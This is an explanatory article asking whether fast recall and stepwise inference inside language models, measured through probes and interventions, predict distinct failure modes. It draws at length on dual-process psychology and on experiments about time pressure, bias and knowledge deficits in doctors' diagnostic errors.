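# Do fast recall and stepwise inference pathways inside language models predict different failure modes?

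## What do "fast recall" and "stepwise inference" mean in a person and in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. "Fast recall" and "stepwise inference" are informal names for two ways a person or a model can reach an answer. Fast recall means retrieving a stored association, and stepwise inference means working out an intermediate result and building on it. Psychologists have argued over a similar division in human thought since the 1970s, and medical educators have tried to use it to reduce diagnostic error. Researchers can now partly see which of the two a language model used by examining its internal computation. Whether this helps predict errors depends a good deal on how the two terms are defined.

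Someone who answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by inference first works out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate item that connects the two steps but isn't named in the question. Someone who has often seen "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" together could answer "Austin" without thinking of Texas. This is a *shortcut*, a direct association that produces an answer to a question that properly needs several steps. "What is the capital of Texas?" has no intermediate step to skip, so people answer it by *direct recall*, which means retrieving the stored association.

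The answer is "Austin" either way, so you can't tell from the answer alone which *route*, or internal process, produced it. But if the question is about a small Texan town that rarely appears in print, there is no association to recall, while anyone who knows which state the town is in can still infer the answer. Inference can fail in more places than recall, because it needs two facts instead of one and has to combine them.

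### Two kinds of thinking in people

Dual-process theory in psychology holds that people think in two ways, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and reflective. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) illustrates the quick way with questions that an educated adult can answer in a split second, such as what half of $100 is or what city the Statue of Liberty is in, while other problems take laborious work. The modern theory dates from the 1970s, when Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied why people fail at simple logical puzzles. Keith Stanovich labeled the two ways System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous.

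In a typical experiment that De Neys describes, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large one 9%, yet people often choose the large tray because it holds more red marbles. The usual explanation is that intuition immediately suggests the large tray and most people never compare the ratios. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call this kind of account default-interventionist, meaning that a quick process yields a default answer and reflection may or may not intervene. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, describe how medicine adopted the same scheme, with quick pattern recognition suggesting a diagnosis and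 slower analysis checking it.

The popular version of the theory describes System 1 as fast, effortless, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and System 2 as the opposite on every count. Osman argued in 2004 that the evidence offered for two systems fits a single system just as well, one in which kinds of reasoning differ by degree. In 2009, Keren and Schul's *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. According to Evans and Stanovich, the paper's main argument is that features such as speed, effort and awareness do not reliably occur together. A person can do something quickly and on purpose, or slowly and without control. *Dual Process Theory* points out that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, but the popular version permits only two.

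Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. In their account, only two features define reflective, or Type 2, thinking. It uses working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, and it involves hypothetical thinking, the ability to consider how things might be apart from how they are. Type 1 processes run by themselves and do not need working memory. The other features usually listed, including speed, are only "typical correlates". Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that a fast answer must come from a Type 1 process, or that bias always does. They also think that critics who require all the features to match perfectly are attacking a straw man, which seems fair. But if speed is only a correlate, response time cannot establish which type of process produced an answer.

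Krajbich and colleagues objected to using speed to classify choices as intuitive or deliberate. They preferred a family of models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, as Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. In these models, the same process produces easy choices quickly and close ones slowly.

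*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) bears on the dispute more directly. In its experiment, 128 people each made sixty choices between two stocks. They saw whether each of four experts rated each stock as good or bad, and how often each expert had been right in the past. Sixty-seven participants were told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and sixty-one to take their time and reflect. The study then tested which of several formal models best fitted each person's choices, decision times and confidence. Some were step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who prefers one stock to the other. Another was a network that weighs all the evidence together until it settles on one option.

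The instructions had a large effect on decision time and on how conscious the decision felt, but they did not change the mix of strategies. The network model fitted most people best in both groups, and nothing suggested that the reflective group had switched to step-by-step rules. More of that group's choices did match what probability theory recommends. So people can slow down, feel that they are deliberating and choose better without changing to a different kind of process. The result comes from one task, with all the evidence in plain view, and nobody had to retrieve a fact and build on it. People may still switch in other tasks, but the result shows that an instruction to think slowly is poor evidence that they have.

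De Neys instead objects to the assumption that only deliberation, and never intuition, can produce certain answers. Early studies seemed to support this assumption. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer, and time pressure made that answer less common. Later replications often found small effects or none. In one meta-analysis that De Neys cites, manipulations that limited deliberation or favoured intuition raised the share of cooperative choices by an average of 3.1%. De Neys concludes that the assumption has no solid support, even in the laboratory problems that made the theory well known.

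A comparison of people and language models should therefore start with whether an intermediate result formed and whether the answer depended on it, rather than with speed. This is hard to observe in people, but researchers can at least look for it in a language model.

### What happens inside a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, typically several dozen.

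Each token keeps its own vector all the way up the stack. A layer does not replace the vector; it computes something and adds the result to what is there already. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for the vector at one position, a layer makes two additions:

x → x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x → x + MLP(x)

*Attention* moves information from one position to another. For each position, it calculates how relevant every earlier position is, then adds a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted by relevance. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a large table of learned numbers, suppresses many of the results, and multiplies what remains by a second table. One can picture it as many small rules of the form "where this pattern is present, add that one".

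After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again, so an output of T tokens takes T passes (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). The probability of the whole output is the product of T probabilities, one for each token given the question and all the output tokens before it.

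Suppose the text is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lower layers might add a pattern for Texas at the position of "Dallas". Attention could carry that pattern to the final position, and higher layers could combine it with "capital" to favour "Austin". This is *latent chaining*, in which the model computes an intermediate result and uses it to choose the next token without writing it down. Alternatively, "Dallas" and "capital" might together favour "Austin" directly, without needing a pattern for Texas. Both can happen in the same pass, each adding to the residual stream. Anthropic's researchers found such a mixture when they traced this question in one of the company's models.

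A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations (its internal numbers) that corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas; it is usually spread over many of those numbers. A *circuit* is a set of features or components together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, for example which state a question is about. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since the model could represent Texas and still answer by shortcut. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes or removes some activations and watches the output. If swapping the Texas pattern for a California one changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the model was using that pattern. Latent chaining means computing an intermediate result *and* using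 it, so a probe can support the first part of the claim, but the second requires an intervention.

### Three contrasts under one pair of words

A model can also write out its steps, as in "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." This is *written reasoning*, better known as chain of thought. A model can therefore reach "Austin" in three ways. Direct recall has no intermediate result, latent chaining has one in the activations, and written reasoning has one in the text. When people speak of fast and slow thinking in machines, they usually mean direct recall and written reasoning, which differ both in whether there is an intermediate result and in whether it is written down.

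*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, distinguishes implicit reasoning, which takes place wholly in the hidden activations, from explicit reasoning, which is written out in words. In the studies it reviews, earlier layers identify the bridge entity, the intermediate item that connects the first item to the last, and later layers use it to complete the inference. The survey also describes questions that models answer through a direct link from the first item to the last, with no sign of the bridge entity in the hidden activations.

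When a model goes straight to "Austin", the word appears after one forward pass, whether the model recalled it or reached it by latent chaining. Both routes use the same layers and practically the same amount of arithmetic, so latent chaining is not literally "slow". When the model writes out its reasoning, "Austin" arrives on about the twelfth pass. A person timing the replies could tell written reasoning from the other two, but not recall from latent chaining.

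Latent chaining is limited by the model's depth. An earlier layer has to produce Texas before a later layer can supply its capital, so a longer chain needs more layers, and a model has a fixed number of them. Pan and colleagues treat this as the main limit on implicit reasoning. Writing a step down gets around it, because the next pass starts again at the first layer with the intermediate result now in the text.

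Other authors draw the distinction differently. Roitman calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one pass or a few. Roitman also reports a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that deep learning, which underlies these models, mostly implements System 1. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a model of the human mind, and calls an immediate reply or a short chain of thought "fast" and a long one "slow". The same network can therefore be classed as System 2, as System 1, or as either depending on how much it writes. Each usage suits its purpose, and Roitman says plainly that the terms are an analogy, but none of them separates recall from latent chaining.

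Leibo and colleagues use the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, which the model in their example reaches by writing out two equations. A model might also answer "5 cents" immediately, either because it solved the equations within a single pass or because it met this widely printed puzzle many times in training and recalled the answer. Models using these two methods would look alike on the original puzzle, but changing the prices would help tell them apart.

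Leibo and colleagues note that a sequence of steps can become automatic with practice, so serial thinking need not take effort. The closest human equivalent of latent chaining may be an expert who runs through a familiar series of inferences without noticing. Written reasoning is arguably a better match than latent chaining for Type 2 thinking as Evans and Stanovich define it, because their definition emphasizes working memory and the text serves as a memory that later steps can draw on. Even so, the match is loose. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four functions of deliberation and separates justifying a response from generating one. Text that a model writes before its answer could also justify a conclusion that the model had already reached by recall.

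### What it would mean to predict an error

Suppose researchers could read the route of every answer perfectly. Whether the route "predicts" errors could still mean several things.

In the plainest sense, a signal predicts failure if it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. In a more demanding sense, it predicts the *failure mode*, a recurring kind of error with a recognisable cause or pattern. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might answer "Houston", a large Texan city often mentioned alongside Dallas, or it might answer "Texas", having found the bridge entity and gone no further. It might also lack the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which would be a *knowledge deficit* whatever the style of reasoning. A signal could flag all three errors without distinguishing them. Another signal might sort known errors by kind but be useless for finding them.

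Some internal signals are available after the model has processed the question but before it starts to answer. An operator could use these to withhold the answer or ask for written reasoning instead. Other signals are available only after the model has answered, as when a researcher traces the circuit behind a particular output. These may explain an error very well and can still be useful for checking, but they come too late to predict it.

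The usual measure for the plainest sense is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a probe gives a risk score to each of a model's seven answers. The three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four correct ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes twelve pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error at 0.9 outranks all four correct answers, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two. The probe therefore ranks the error higher in nine of the twelve pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. Ties count as half, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

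AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC does not mean that the scores can be read as probabilities. For that, they must be *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers given a 70% risk turn out wrong. Roitman uses spam filters to show how much calibration and AUROC can differ. In a batch of 1,000 emails, 600 are spam. One filter assigns every email a 60% chance of being spam, which is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, since every pair is a tie. Another gives half of the emails 95% and the other half 5%, when the true shares of spam in the two halves are 80% and 40%. This second filter is poorly calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.71.

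The hardest requirement for a route signal is to add information beyond the question's difficulty and the model's confidence, which are already easy to measure. Confidence is a flawed measure. Roitman warns that token probabilities come from training on text rather than on decisions, and that the percentages models state in words are notoriously unreliable. But these numbers take almost no effort to obtain, so an internal measurement is worth the trouble only if it does better.

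If a model uses different routes for easy and hard questions, the route can seem to predict errors even when it adds nothing to what difficulty already predicts. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 easy questions by recall and 20 by latent chaining, with the proportions reversed for 100 hard questions. Whichever route it takes, it gets 10% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Recall then produces 16 errors in 100 answers and chaining produces 34, so chaining looks about twice as error-prone. A score that flags chained answers would have an AUROC of 0.62 overall, but 0.5, or chance, within either difficulty group. A fair test would first predict errors from difficulty and the model's confidence, then add the route and check whether the predictions improve on fresh questions.

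## Do doctors make fewer diagnostic errors when they slow down?

In most experiments, telling doctors to slow down has made little or no difference to how often they reach the right diagnosis. Rushing them has lowered their accuracy in some experiments, mostly those in which it cut their time by more than a third. Speed is a poor guide to how someone is thinking, but much of the advice on avoiding diagnostic errors relies on it. Researchers can also change a doctor's speed much more easily than they can change how the doctor reaches an answer.

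The common view in medicine is that quick intuition causes errors and slower analysis can catch them. Croskerry and Nimmo (2011) call intuitive reasoning "error-prone" and analytical reasoning "generally more reliable". For example, a doctor who sees a patient with chest pain might immediately think of a heart attack and miss a tear in the aorta. On this view, the doctor might have noticed a finding that did not fit if they had taken a little more time. Monteiro (2013), in *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's advice for such moments: "slow down, and ask for reinforcement from System 2".

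In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) reject this view, which they consider prevalent in their field. They say it assumes that intuition is less accurate than analysis and that analysis can detect and correct intuition's mistakes. Not all its defenders equate intuition with speed. *Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a commentary on the dispute by Croskerry, Petrie and colleagues, calls intuitive processes only "typically fast". Still, the advice to slow down makes sense only if extra time tends to reduce errors, which researchers can test.

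### Slower diagnoses are more often wrong

In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy* (2012), Sherbino, Dore and colleagues asked 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a national licensing exam to diagnose 25 written cases of varying difficulty. Faster diagnoses tended to be more accurate, the opposite of what one would expect if haste caused most errors. The correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.54, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The pattern held in 23 of the 25 cases individually, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for exam scores.

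Perhaps the quick graduates were better diagnosticians in ways the exam did not measure. To rule this out, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared each doctor's correct diagnoses with that doctor's incorrect ones. They gave eight written cases to 117 residents (doctors in specialist training) at two Dutch hospitals and one American one. Adjusted for case length, correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129. Staal and colleagues call the study a randomised experiment in the paper's title, but they randomised only which practice cases the residents saw beforehand. The residents took as long as they liked, so the comparison of times is observational.

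In observational data, the time doctors spend on a diagnosis is a misleading guide to whether slowing down helps, because hard cases take longer and doctors get them wrong more often. In Alqahtani's *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic performance*, nineteen residents working without time pressure spent an average of 108 seconds on straightforward cases and scored 0.81 out of 1. On complex cases they spent 205 seconds and scored 0.26. Pooling these cases would link longer deliberation to lower scores, but that would not mean the residents should have given the complex cases less thought.

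The two observational studies each deal with half of this problem. Sherbino and colleagues looked at one case at a time, which removes differences between cases. However, a case that is easy for a doctor who has seen the disease many times may be hard for one who has only read about it, and in 19 of their 25 cases the graduates with more experience of the diagnosis were more accurate. Staal and colleagues compared doctors with themselves, which removes differences in general ability but not the differences in difficulty among the eight cases. They acknowledge that relative difficulty could explain part of their result.

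Response time may still help to predict errors. If a doctor has taken unusually long over a diagnosis, that is a reason to check it, whether or not the delay caused any harm. Staal and colleagues also found weak evidence that response time predicts some errors better than others. Their practice cases were meant to make residents think of a particular wrong diagnosis. When residents made that error, they took 115 seconds, the same as for correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. If this difference held up, a warning based on slowness would miss errors that come from a ready association. However, the difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the practice cases had not reliably produced the intended error.

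### Telling doctors to be quick or careful

An experiment can separate the effect of time from the effect of case difficulty. If researchers give all the doctors the same cases and randomly choose which ones to tell to hurry, the two groups will differ in skill and experience only by chance. If their accuracy then differs by more than chance would produce, the instruction to hurry must be the cause.

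*The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) came close to this design. Second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools diagnosed 20 computer-based cases in internal medicine. In 2010, 96 residents were told to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. In 2011, 108 others were told to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case with 45.0% accuracy, and the quick group averaged 69 seconds with 44.5% accuracy.

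Within each group, wrong diagnoses again took longer than right ones, by an average of 17 seconds. This correlation between time and error appeared in the same data in which an extra 20 seconds per case made no visible difference to accuracy. The study's main weakness is that it assigned instructions by year of testing rather than at random. If the 2011 residents were slightly weaker, the study could have missed a benefit of care.

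Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) closed that gap in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* by assigning the instructions at random. They gave 20 written cases to 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians. One group had about 30 minutes, saw a running timer and was told to imagine a crowded emergency department. The other had 45 minutes and was told to consider all the data before deciding. The researchers also interrupted participants during half of the cases, first with a simulated page that gave them a four-digit telephone extension to remember, then with a multiple-choice question that replaced the case on the screen until they answered it correctly.

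The hurried participants took 55 seconds per case and the others took 73. According to the manuscript version in Monteiro's thesis, residents scored 43% whether or not they were hurried, while emergency physicians scored 70% when hurried and 71% when not. Interruptions added about eight seconds but did not change accuracy. The emergency physicians were faster than the residents and far more accurate.

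Monteiro's thesis contains another randomised comparison. Residents told to take less time spent 97 seconds per case and scored 60%, while those told to take more time spent 111 seconds and scored 64%. The difference was not statistically significant, but four more correct diagnoses in every hundred would be worth having if the gain were real.

Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, set time limits instead. They randomly divided 36 fourth-year trainees in maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar into two groups of 18, and gave one group 15 minutes and the other 30 for the same ten written cases. The groups spent 52 and 68 seconds per case, respectively, and made similar numbers of errors (p = 0.74). But at 68 seconds per case, all ten take just over 11 minutes, so even the group with 30 minutes would, on average, have finished within the shorter limit. This was therefore hardly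 a test of severe time pressure. Nor was the study by Monteiro and colleagues, whose hurried participants spent about 18 of their 30 minutes on the cases themselves.

Other experiments have varied the time far more. In one described by Pelaccia and colleagues, residents and staff saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and one second, and judged whether each was normal. They were right about 70% to 83% of the time, with only a small improvement at the longer exposures. In a second experiment, with exposures of one to 20 seconds, people spotted slightly more abnormalities when they had more time, but also raised more false alarms. Overall accuracy barely changed between five and 20 seconds. Trained doctors evidently need very little time to sense that something is wrong with an image. Time could matter more when they have to work out which disease explains a page of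 symptoms and test results.

*Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, a 2021 online study of emergency physicians and senior residents, also found no detectable effect of time pressure. However, how the researchers framed the case did change the physicians' chance of identifying the diagnosis of interest.

### Taking a second look

One could object that general instructions to slow down make doctors spend extra time on every case, including those they have already got right. It might be better to let them go back and reconsider the answers they doubt.

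Monteiro tried this with the residents who had worked quickly in the thesis experiment. After diagnosing 16 cases, they reviewed each one and could change their diagnosis. Half could reread the full case, while the rest saw only limited information. The residents changed about 8% of their diagnoses. Most of the changes were improvements, but there were so few that average accuracy rose only from 60.5% to 61.5%. Residents changed fewer than one in five of the diagnoses that were completely wrong. They spent only about 17 seconds on each case the second time, compared with 97 the first time, so most of them can't have reconsidered very deeply.

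Voluntary revision looked more useful in Hess, Lipner and colleagues' *Blink or think* (2015), an analysis of keystrokes from 500 residents taking an American certification exam. The residents changed their answers to about 12% of the diagnostic questions. They were almost twice as likely to change a wrong answer to a right one as the reverse, and the benefit was greater on complex cases. An exam that lists the possible answers may make revision easier, because residents can recognise a diagnosis they hadn't thought of. The residents also chose which answers to change, so the result doesn't show that they would have gained by reconsidering all the others.

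*The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues, cites a 2020 experiment, *Think twice*, in which simply returning to the case to check the first diagnosis improved accuracy. Their own study is harder to interpret. They gave 52 cardiology residents 12 chest pain cases in two rounds. Some saw the heart tracing first and then the patient's history, and the others saw them in the opposite order. Residents who spent longer on the second round improved more (correlation 0.60).

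The correlation may not show that taking more time helps, because the second round also gave residents new information, and the history was more useful than the tracing. Residents who got the history second spent about 65 seconds reading it and raised their score from 0.49 to 0.74. Those who got the tracing second spent about 40 seconds on it and hardly improved on the 0.73 they had already reached. If the correlation covers both groups together, as it appears to, much of it could come from this difference between the groups, even if extra time didn't help any individual resident.

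None of this tests deliberate reflection, in which doctors use the extra time to list the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis.

### When hurrying does harm

The main opposing evidence comes from three randomised experiments in Alqahtani's doctoral thesis, all with senior internal medicine residents in Riyadh. Each resident diagnosed eight written cases. After every case, those under time pressure saw one bar showing the work remaining and another showing the time left. The bars were rigged to make the residents feel behind schedule however fast they worked.

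In the first experiment, with 37 residents, the pressured group was only about 12 seconds faster per case despite the deception, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy was nearly identical. Alqahtani reasonably concludes that either time pressure does no harm or the residents did not feel enough of it.

For the second experiment, Alqahtani added written messages, such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule". The 23 pressured residents spent 96 seconds per case, while the 19 in the control group, which had no time instructions, spent 152. The pressured group scored 0.33 out of 1 and the control group 0.51 (p = 0.012), which amounts to 37% more errors under pressure. The third experiment repeated the procedure with 75 residents. Those under pressure took 86 seconds per case and scored 0.44, while the control group took 182 seconds and scored 0.53 (p = 0.01). The difference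 in score was half as large as in the second experiment, although the difference in time was greater, so accuracy does not seem to fall in proportion to the time removed.

| Experiment | Participants | Seconds per case, faster and slower group | Accuracy, faster and slower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues (not randomised) | 204 residents | 69 and 89 | 44.5% and 45.0% |
| Monteiro and colleagues | 152 residents, 46 emergency physicians | 55 and 73 | residents 43% and 43%; physicians 70% and 71% |
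| Monteiro, thesis experiment | residents | 97 and 111 | 60% and 64% |
| Khan and colleagues | 36 surgical trainees | 52 and 68 | no significant difference |
| Alqahtani, first | 37 residents | 144 and 156 | 53% and 54% |
| Alqahtani, second | 42 residents | 96 and 152 | 33% and 51% |
| Alqahtani, third | 75 residents | 86 and 182 | 44% and 53% |

The simplest way to reconcile these results is that working slightly faster has little effect on accuracy, but working much faster can reduce it. In the five comparisons with no significant effect, the faster group saved between 12 and 20 seconds per case. In the two with a significant effect, it saved 56 and 96 seconds. The absolute times are less informative because the cases differed. For example, Alqahtani's pressured residents spent about as long per case as the residents Norman and colleagues told to be careful.

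The studies also made different comparisons. Norman and colleagues, like Monteiro and colleagues, compared quick work with careful work and had no group working at its usual pace. Alqahtani compared a control group working at its own pace with a group that was rushed. The thesis therefore gives good evidence that doctors do worse when rushed, but it does not test whether doctors who are not being rushed would do better by slowing down, which is what the usual advice is about.

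Alqahtani offers two further explanations for the conflict: extra time doesn't help on very hard cases, and experienced doctors withstand pressure better. Both rest on subgroup analyses of the second experiment that were chosen after the results were in. On the four hardest cases, the harm from time pressure was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08), but that analysis left out half the cases, so the harm may still have been there. The more experienced half of the residents showed no sign of harm (p = 0.65), but that comparison involved only about twenty people. Both explanations are plausible, and the strong performance of the hurried emergency physicians fits the second, but neither has been properly tested.

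These experiments also don't show that the pressured residents failed because they relied on intuition. In the third experiment, pressured residents reported more stress than the others (5.8 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale). When asked afterwards which other diagnoses they had considered, they named fewer plausible ones (0.37 per case against 0.51). Alqahtani concludes that pressure lowers accuracy by raising stress and by reducing the number of hypotheses residents consider. But the statistical model behind this conclusion left out accuracy, because the residents reported their stress and alternatives after they had made their diagnoses. The model showed that pressure raised stress and reduced alternatives, but not that either one caused the errors.

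Alqahtani also points out that pressure might damage intuition by reducing the number or quality of the first ideas that come to mind. In that case, the pressured residents would have made more errors because their quick thinking had got worse, not because they relied on it more. Forst and Glöckner found that people choosing between stocks can change pace without changing strategy, but the medical experiments didn't measure which strategy the doctors used.

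### How much a null result can rule out

The trial with interruptions found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one. Monteiro calculated that it had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. It would usually have missed a benefit of two points, which is one extra correct diagnosis in fifty. The trial is therefore good evidence that an extra 18 seconds doesn't have a large benefit, but only weak evidence about whether it has a small one.

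Khan and colleagues can rule out much less. The trainees made about three errors in ten cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. For two groups of 18, that implies a margin of error of roughly 1.3 errors on the difference between them, so the slower group could have made one error more or one fewer per ten cases without the study detecting it. Their paper correctly concludes that time had no significant effect, but a reader could easily take that to mean time had no effect.

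Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) chose a more careful title for their paper, *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. They ran three experiments with 42, 78 and 30 residents, and interruptions did not measurably lower accuracy in any of them. After the first, they suspected that they had tested too few people and that the interruptions, which were word puzzles, were too unlike medical work. For the second, they recruited more residents and used realistic requests from colleagues. In the third, they added time pressure. These results make a large effect of interruptions less likely, but 30 people are too few to rule out a modest one.

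Most participants in these studies were trainees, who may not be the doctors that slowing down helps or harms most. Experienced doctors recognise more diseases on sight and may need extra time less, but they may also be more inclined to trust a mistaken first impression. The 46 emergency physicians in the trial by Monteiro and colleagues are the main exception, and their scores of 70% and 71% provide no evidence that experts need to slow down, at least on cases of that kind.

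A written case also gives doctors the history, examination and test results all at once, so they can use extra time only to think about them. With a real patient, they could ask another question or look something up. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment in which participants could look things up. They first answered 16 clinical questions without help or time limits and got 31% to 36% right, about what they would get by guessing among three options. They then answered again using a system for searching the medical literature, and got 65% right under low time pressure, 55% under medium pressure and 41% under high pressure. More time helped these participants because they could use it to find information they lacked.

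## Are diagnostic errors caused by bias or by missing knowledge, and when does reflection help?

Bias and missing knowledge both seem to cause diagnostic errors. They are hard to separate, because a misleading first impression does most harm to doctors who lack the knowledge to recognize that it is wrong. Structured reflection reduces errors modestly on average. It seems to help most when a case is difficult or misleading and the doctor already knows enough to solve it, which would explain why it has worked better with residents than with students.

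### Two explanations of one mistake

Suppose the doctor from the earlier example sees a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain, diagnoses a heart attack and misses a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. On the bias account, the doctor knew how such tears present but didn't use that knowledge. A heart attack came to mind first, perhaps because the doctor had treated one the day before, and it seemed to fit. Psychologists call judging something likely because it comes easily to mind *availability bias*. Accepting the diagnosis without considering others is *premature closure*. The proposed remedy is to teach doctors to recognise situations that invite these biases and to check their first impressions.

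Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue instead in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking, and that the underlying cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge. Fast thinking depends on associative memory, so a patient's findings bring to mind the most similar stored cases. A doctor who has seen hundreds of heart attacks and no aortic tears will think of a heart attack because they have few other similar cases to recall.

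Slow thinking can fail too, because it depends on working memory and on formal knowledge, such as the signs of each disease. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, puts working memory's capacity at about four items. A doctor comparing three diagnoses against a dozen findings can easily lose track of one. Doctors also can't use a sign they never learned, however carefully they think.

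Part of the dispute is about terms. If the doctor knew the signs of an aortic tear but didn't think of them, one side would call that availability bias and the other a lack of access to knowledge. It isn't a knowledge deficit in the strict sense, since the doctor's knowledge was neither missing nor wrong. Language models can also fail to recall facts they store. But the two accounts also imply different ways to reduce errors. Training doctors to recognise biases should help if bias is the main cause, while teaching them more about the diseases should help more if the main cause is a problem with knowledge.

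### Why past errors don't settle it

Reviews of real errors seem to favour the bias account. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals that attributed only about 3% to knowledge deficits and the vast majority to flawed reasoning, such as giving one finding too much weight. In one case, doctors diagnosed sepsis in a patient who had a bone marrow disorder and a high but stable white-cell count.

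That looks like faulty reasoning, but perhaps the doctors didn't know that the disorder could present in this way. Mamede and colleagues point out that a reviewer can often see what went wrong but not why. The 3% figure may therefore leave out many errors in which missing knowledge led to the bad reasoning.

Reviewers also judge differently once they know the outcome. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study in which physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written cases. The physicians agreed on which biases were present no more than chance would predict. They found twice as many biases when the last sentence of a case revealed that the diagnosis was wrong as when the diagnosis was right.

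Software can at least apply the same definitions of bias to every case. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* reports one or more of the measured biases in 51% of the cases that pathologists got wrong, so about half of the errors showed none of the biases the software could detect. It also reports mental shortcuts in 21% of the cases they got right, so taking a shortcut did not always lead to a wrong answer.

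### Creating a bias in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by trying to cause the bias themselves. Sílvia Mamede's group did this in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), with 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then diagnosed eight new cases without analysing them in detail. Four of the new cases had findings similar to those of earlier cases but different diagnoses.

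The look-alike cases misled the second-year residents, who scored 1.55 out of 4 on them and 2.19 on the others (p = 0.03). These residents also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the others (p = 0.046).

This is hard to explain with any simple version of the knowledge account, because an extra year of training should have protected the second-year residents. Perhaps they had enough experience to notice a resemblance but not enough to recognize that it was misleading. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 18 residents in each year.

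In a later experiment, reading about a disease was enough to mislead residents. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry for one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what they took to be an unrelated study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. But Staal and colleagues followed the Mamede group's method, and their practice cases did not reliably mislead residents. Researchers can induce availability bias, but not dependably, and these experiments don't measure how often it causes errors in ordinary practice.

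In their 2020 study, Mamede and colleagues examined which doctors are vulnerable. Sixty-two residents went through a similar procedure and then took a rapid test of their knowledge of the diseases involved. The researchers divided the residents into two equal groups by how well they recognised *discriminating features*, the findings that distinguish one disease from others that look like it.

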